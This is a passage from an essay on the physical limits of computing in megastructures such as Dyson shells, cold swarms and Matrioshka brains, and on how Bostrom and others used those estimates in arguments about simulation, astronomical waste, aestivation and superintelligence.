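If one shell is enough, its best temperature depends on which resource is scarce, and Wright assumes it is material. A small collector does the most work very near the star, because the stronger light makes up for the lower efficiency. He puts the best distance at about 1.6 times the star's radius. A surface there would be about 4,600 K, hotter than the melting point of any known material, so in practice the collector should be as close as its parts can withstand. Spreading the collectors further out makes sense only once they have captured most of the light.

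The table strongly supports this argument. The material for one 300 K shell would make 123 equally thick shells at 1,000 K, and if each surrounded a star like the Sun, together they would erase 32 times as many bits. Each would also have a tenth of the signal delay. Crowding is a drawback, however. Curtis, Wright and colleagues cite calculations by the astronomer Brian Lacki showing that collisions could destroy an uncontrolled swarm within a few orbits. An orbit at 0.16 AU takes about three weeks, so the hot swarm would need constant steering.

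The argument for running such machines cold is based on energy. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, argued that a civilization trying to compute as much as possible would wrap its whole galaxy in a screen barely warmer than the cosmic microwave background. He noted that, apart from the formation of black holes, the largest source of entropy in the universe today is interstellar dust, which absorbs starlight and re-emits it at around 20 K. A computing civilization would want to do the same deliberately. To save material, he proposed tiny wire antennas, which can absorb as much long-wavelength light as dust grains a thousand times their mass. Light would take about 65,000 years to cross a screen 10,000 parsecs in radius. Lacki searched a catalogue of microwave sources for such galaxies and found none among the some three million that the search covered, though this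 result doesn't show which design is best.

Wright himself had some sympathy for this view. In his 2020 review, he estimated that a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun achieves only about one percent of the maximum rate. But he thought that practical considerations, above all the amount of material needed, weighed strongly against temperatures near the background. Using extremely thin films doesn't easily solve this problem. He calculated that one Jupiter mass could form a shell 9,000 AU in radius if the shell were ten nanometres thick, but sunlight would push such a light film outward harder than gravity pulled it in.

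In the most direct reply to Wright, *Slysh haloes* (2026), Garrett accepts Wright's formulas but argues that a long-lived civilization may run short of energy before material. He proposes a sparse swarm at 5 to 28 K, named after the astronomer Vyacheslav Slysh, an early advocate of searching for cold Dyson spheres. With film weighing 5 grams per square metre, similar to today's solar sails, a swarm at 12 K that used a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would weigh 8 × 10^22 kg, slightly more than the Kuiper belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. A swarm at the same temperature that used all of the Sun's output would weigh 0.4 Jupiter masses.

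These masses are attainable, but that doesn't show that running cold is the better use of the material. A complete 300 K shell of the same film would weigh a twentieth as much as Garrett's sparse swarm and could erase nearly 400 times as many bits per second. The swarm gets about 26 times as many erasures from each joule, but it lets 99.99 percent of the sunlight escape. That light can't be saved for later, so the available energy is not what limits the swarm. Garrett's argument applies better to a civilization that already captures all of its star's light and has material to spare, or to one that runs on stored fuel.

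He has another argument that does not depend on the energy needed to erase bits. High-temperature superconductors work without refrigeration beyond about 9 AU from the Sun, and niobium does beyond about 900 AU. Circuits with almost no electrical resistance could make reversible computing much easier, and a count of erasures doesn't include reversible steps. On these numbers, though, the cold swarm would need to do nearly 400 times as many steps per erased bit as the 300 K shell to match the shell's total.

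## What have the estimates been used to argue about superintelligence and the value of the future?

Nick Bostrom has used these figures in three arguments. He used Bradbury's estimate of 10^42 operations per second in two papers from 2003, and 10^47 in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Simulating human history

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations like ours survive long enough to build enormous computers, almost none of the survivors simulate their ancestors in large numbers, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

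The argument uses a simple fraction. Let f_P be the share of civilizations at our level that reach the advanced stage, f_I the share of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilization runs. If each simulation contains as many people as a real history, the share of people like us who are simulated is

f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

When N is enormous, this is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to zero. The computing estimates matter only as evidence that N could be enormous.

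Bostrom estimates that all human thought so far has taken 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He assumes that 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, with 30 million seconds in a year, and that a brain performs 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. Multiplying these inputs gives 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, about 15 times his estimate. An earlier draft, Bostrom (2001), *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, gave a range of 10^32 to 10^35.

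He also describes the 10^42 machine as a computer with the mass of a large planet, whereas Bradbury's figure requires the Sun's entire output. Neither error weakens the argument. Zeus, with a bare surface at room temperature, could run about 5 × 10^33 instructions per second, so it could simulate the most computationally demanding version of human history in 50 minutes, or about 10,000 times in a year. If only one civilization in a thousand at our level ever did this, simulated people would still outnumber real ones by ten to one. A machine that does 10^42 or 10^47 operations per second would only let f_P and f_I be smaller before the conclusion fails.

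Bostrom's claim that a simulation would use less than a millionth of the machine's power "for one second" describes an amount of computing, not how long the simulation would take. Fitting 50,000 years of history into one second would require each simulated brain to run 1.6 trillion times faster than a real one, and light would travel only about 0.2 micrometres in the time available to simulate a millisecond of brain activity. The machine would have to run many histories side by side at lower speed, and it would complete the same number of them in the end.

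Simulating people's surroundings takes less computation than one might expect, because the simulator can leave out microscopic detail until somebody looks for it. Computers inside the simulation are an exception, and Bostrom notes that simulating them might eventually take more computation than simulating brains. At 10^14 operations per second each, simulating the brains of everyone now alive would take the combined rated speed of about 180 million B200 chips.

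He did not conclude that we live in a simulation. He thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three possibilities.

### Lives lost to delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) used the same figure of 10^42 operations per second to estimate how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. At 10^42 operations per second for each star and 10^17 for each brain, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 potential lives. That is about 3 × 10^28 per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. Under a fallback estimate with no digital minds and 10^10 biological humans per star, delay still loses more than 10^13 potential lives per second.

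Numbers like these seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose that settled space supports V lives per year for T years. A delay of d years costs Vd lives. Raising the probability of ever settling it by p gains pVT lives. The two are equal when

d = pT

and V has dropped out. If T is a billion years, one percentage point of risk is worth ten million years of delay, and this would be equally true if each star supported a single village. Bostrom's advice to put safety before speed therefore doesn't depend on 10^42 at all.

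The number of lives does matter when comparing reducing the risk of extinction with helping people today. Over a billion years, the supercluster could hold 10^45 digital lives or 10^30 biological ones. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then be worth 10^25 digital lives or 10^10 biological ones, and even the smaller number is more than everyone now alive. A critic can fairly reply that nobody can tell whether an action lowers the risk by one part in 10^20 or raises it by as much. Larger estimates make smaller changes in risk seem worth pursuing, and smaller changes are harder to verify.

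The phrase "astronomical waste" has also changed meaning. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people who cite it in support of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion. Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay.

### From 10^42 to 10^47

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the calculation to every star that probes could reach before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range. At 99 percent of the speed of light, that is about 2 × 10^20 stars. If each supports 10^47 operations per second for 10^18 seconds, the total is about 10^85 operations. He assumed that a brain emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^27 operations for a century of life, which gave him 10^58 possible lives. At half the speed of light, the probes would reach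 only 6 × 10^18 stars, enough for about 2 × 10^56 lives.

Bostrom presents 10^58 as a lower bound based on designs in the technical literature. But an endnote shows that he got the underlying figure of 10^47 operations per second by dividing 10^26 watts by the Landauer limit at 300 K. This is a thermodynamic limit on bit erasures, and he treats each erasure as one of the operations an emulation needs. Rod logic would reach only about 10^42. He does list reversible computing among the reasons the true total might be higher. It makes 10^47 a possible speed for some future machine, but not a lower bound.

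The two figures imply very different power use per mind. Rod logic does 10^16 instructions per joule, so a mind that needs 10^17 per second would draw 10 watts, half as much as a human brain. At the Landauer limit, a mind that needs 10^18 per second would draw 0.003 watts.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, avoided counting operations by assuming that a digital mind uses 20 watts, as a brain does. The Sun's full output would then support 2 × 10^25 minds, close to the 10^25 per star in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Someone who doubts that rod logic will ever work can therefore still reach roughly Bostrom's figure, provided that a digital mind can be as efficient as a biological one.

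Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, keeps the older figure of 10^42 operations per second for a star and assumes 10^16 for a person. It concludes that a star could support at least 10^25 people, although its inputs give 10^26. Its total for the reachable universe is 10^54 years of good-quality life, or 10^52 lives of a century each, which is a millionth of Bostrom's 2014 figure.

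### Brains, consciousness and possible people

Estimates of how much computation a brain performs vary even more than estimates of how much a star could power. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Open Philanthropy, 2020). One method, which models the signals between neurons and the changes involved in learning, gives between 10^13 and 10^17 floating-point operations per second. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent.

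The table repeats the calculation from *Superintelligence* for three kinds of computer and three estimates of the computing power a mind requires. It keeps Bostrom's figures of 2 × 10^20 stars, 10^18 seconds and 100 years per life.

| Computer around each star | Lives at 10^15 per second | Lives at 10^18 per second | Lives at 10^21 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 chips, 1.7 × 10^39 | 10^53 | 10^50 | 10^47 |
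| Rod logic, 10^42 | 6 × 10^55 | 6 × 10^52 | 6 × 10^49 |
| Landauer limit at 300 K, 10^47 | 6 × 10^60 | 6 × 10^57 | 6 × 10^54 |

Moving from 10^42 to 10^47 multiplies the number of lives by a hundred thousand, and moving from one outer column to the other changes it by a factor of a million. The requirement for emulation could be at the high end. Carlsmith asked how much computing would match what brains can do, and reproducing a particular person might take much more than performing the same tasks.

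Every entry in the table is far above Bostrom's estimate of about 10^35 biological human lives. He supposes that a tenth of the reachable stars each support a billion people for a billion years. But if emulations have no experiences, the digital lives add nothing to the total. In his simulation paper, Bostrom assumes that copying a brain's computation in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would also produce its experiences. He calls this view "quite widely accepted" and offers no new argument for it.

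Counting digital lives also assumes that they come in distinct units. Bostrom himself suggests in his book that software minds able to swap memories and skills might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate people. Newberry deals with this by assuming that "human-life-equivalents" will remain a meaningful moral unit over cosmological timescales. This makes it possible to add up lives, but a reader who rejects the assumption has no obvious way to convert operations into welfare.

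People also disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, says it is if the life would have been worth living. Bostrom argues that many other views lead to a similar conclusion, so long as some important part of value adds up across people and doesn't shrink too quickly with time. On a person-affecting view, which is concerned mainly with people who exist or will exist anyway, extinction would be bad chiefly because it cut short existing lives, by perhaps 40 years each. That loss would be terrible, but comparable to other large human tragedies.

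Bostrom adds that if people alive today have even a 1 percent chance of surviving to enjoy the resources of space, a person-affecting utilitarian has a strong reason to want fast progress as well as safety, because delay would let some of those people die of old age. The practical advice can therefore change with the moral theory, though it stays the same whether the estimate is 10^42 or 10^47.

Newberry distinguishes possible lives from expected ones and puts the expected future at around 10^30 lives. That is hard to reconcile with Newberry's own estimate of 10^54 lives if digital people settle the whole reachable universe, because even a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome would contribute 10^48 expected lives. An expected total of this kind depends almost entirely on the probability the estimator gives to the scenario with the most lives.

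### Waiting for a colder universe

These totals assume that civilizations use starlight as it arrives. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) asks whether civilizations would do better to wait before computing. The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the cosmic microwave background is cooling. In about 1.4 trillion years the universe will approach a final temperature of 2.7 × 10^-30 K, at which a joule could erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Reversible computing doesn't remove the incentive to wait, because correcting errors and preparing fresh memory still require erasing bits.

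An ancient civilization might therefore secure its territory and aestivate, or go dormant as some animals do through a hot summer. This would explain why astronomers see no aliens. The hypothesis requires that such civilizations arose long before ours, can hold large regions against rivals, can coordinate over immense periods and are almost invisible while dormant. It also predicts that they would suppress natural processes that waste the resources they are saving. Below about 10^-8 K, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of memory errors, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization could reasonably start computing then, in about 270 billion years, rather than wait for the full gain. A joule would then power about 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

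Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a computer doesn't have to discard its entropy into the background radiation. If a civilization has a hot body and a cold one, an engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting entropy into the colder body, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the bodies are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky, so the civilization loses nothing by erasing them now instead of later.

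Waiting pays only after a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a uniform temperature. The sky is then the only cold place left. For matter with heat capacity C and temperature T_R, under a sky at temperature T, the greatest number of erasures is

C / (k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

With matter at 300 K, the second bracket is about 94 when the sky is at 3 K and about 9,990 when it is at 0.03 K, so waiting for the sky to cool a hundredfold would yield 106 times as many erasures. Bennett and colleagues see a reason to act early until that stage, because a civilization gains by taking control of as much matter as possible, even matter that is not yet useful. They warn that their model leaves out features of an expanding universe, such as the falling density of photons, which could undermine both sides' arguments. Sandberg confirmed that they had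 summarised his argument fairly, and their central objection seems sound.

A Matrioshka brain, however, radiates its waste heat into the sky, and using energy this way forfeits a later gain. Leaving it switched off would still save no energy, since the star shines whether or not anyone computes with the light. Its owners would have to store the light or put out the star. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) includes aestivation among current explanations for the absence of visible aliens, while noting the criticism. It adds that a civilization could concentrate its computing at home and still send probes that need few resources to nearby stars.

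### Room above the human brain

Arguments about superintelligence need only show that the human brain is far from the best thinking machine that physics allows. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at around two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres per second, so a brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres for any two parts to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. An electronic system with the same delay could be the size of a dwarf planet, about 530 km in radius. Bostrom's comparison leaves out heat. Sandberg's quantum-dot ball could reach a similar size only by running at 3 percent of full speed, with its surface at 3,600 K.

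Most of the apparent room for improvement over the human brain comes from using more power. Bradbury's machine does about 4 × 10^27 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for the brain. The Sun's output is 2 × 10^25 times the brain's 20 watts, so better hardware accounts for a factor of only about 200. Such a machine could run an immense number of human-like minds, but it doesn't follow that it could run one mind that many times better.

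Signal delay hardly affects a multitude of separate emulations, but it confines a single mind thinking a million times faster than a person to a radius of about 15 metres. A ball of that size with a bare surface at 300 K could radiate 1.3 megawatts, enough at rod-logic efficiency for 1.3 × 10^22 instructions per second, or 13 million times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. If rod logic works and coolant can bring the heat to the surface, a machine the size of a large building would be far beyond human speed, so the estimates for planet-sized and star-powered computers add little to the case for superintelligence.

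A more basic objection is that performing many operations does not make a computer intelligent. Bostrom largely agrees. He notes that human brains probably have less raw computing power than elephant and whale brains, and he doubts that an office full of hack writers could produce a novel to match Proust's. Carlsmith's estimate likewise depends on having the right software. More computing does help developers train larger models and try more designs, but nobody knows how far that benefit continues.

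The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, objects to a later step in the argument, the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring "a correspondingly large increase in power". A very intelligent machine would still need materials, equipment and time to carry out its plans.

That objection applies especially to recent AI forecasts. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026), written for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describes a common claim that the world will become unrecognisable a few years after AI research is automated, with nanotechnology, Dyson swarms and near-light-speed spacecraft. Denain and Ho want forecasters to think harder about what building a Dyson sphere would take. The estimates of operations per second don't help with this, because they describe a finished machine.
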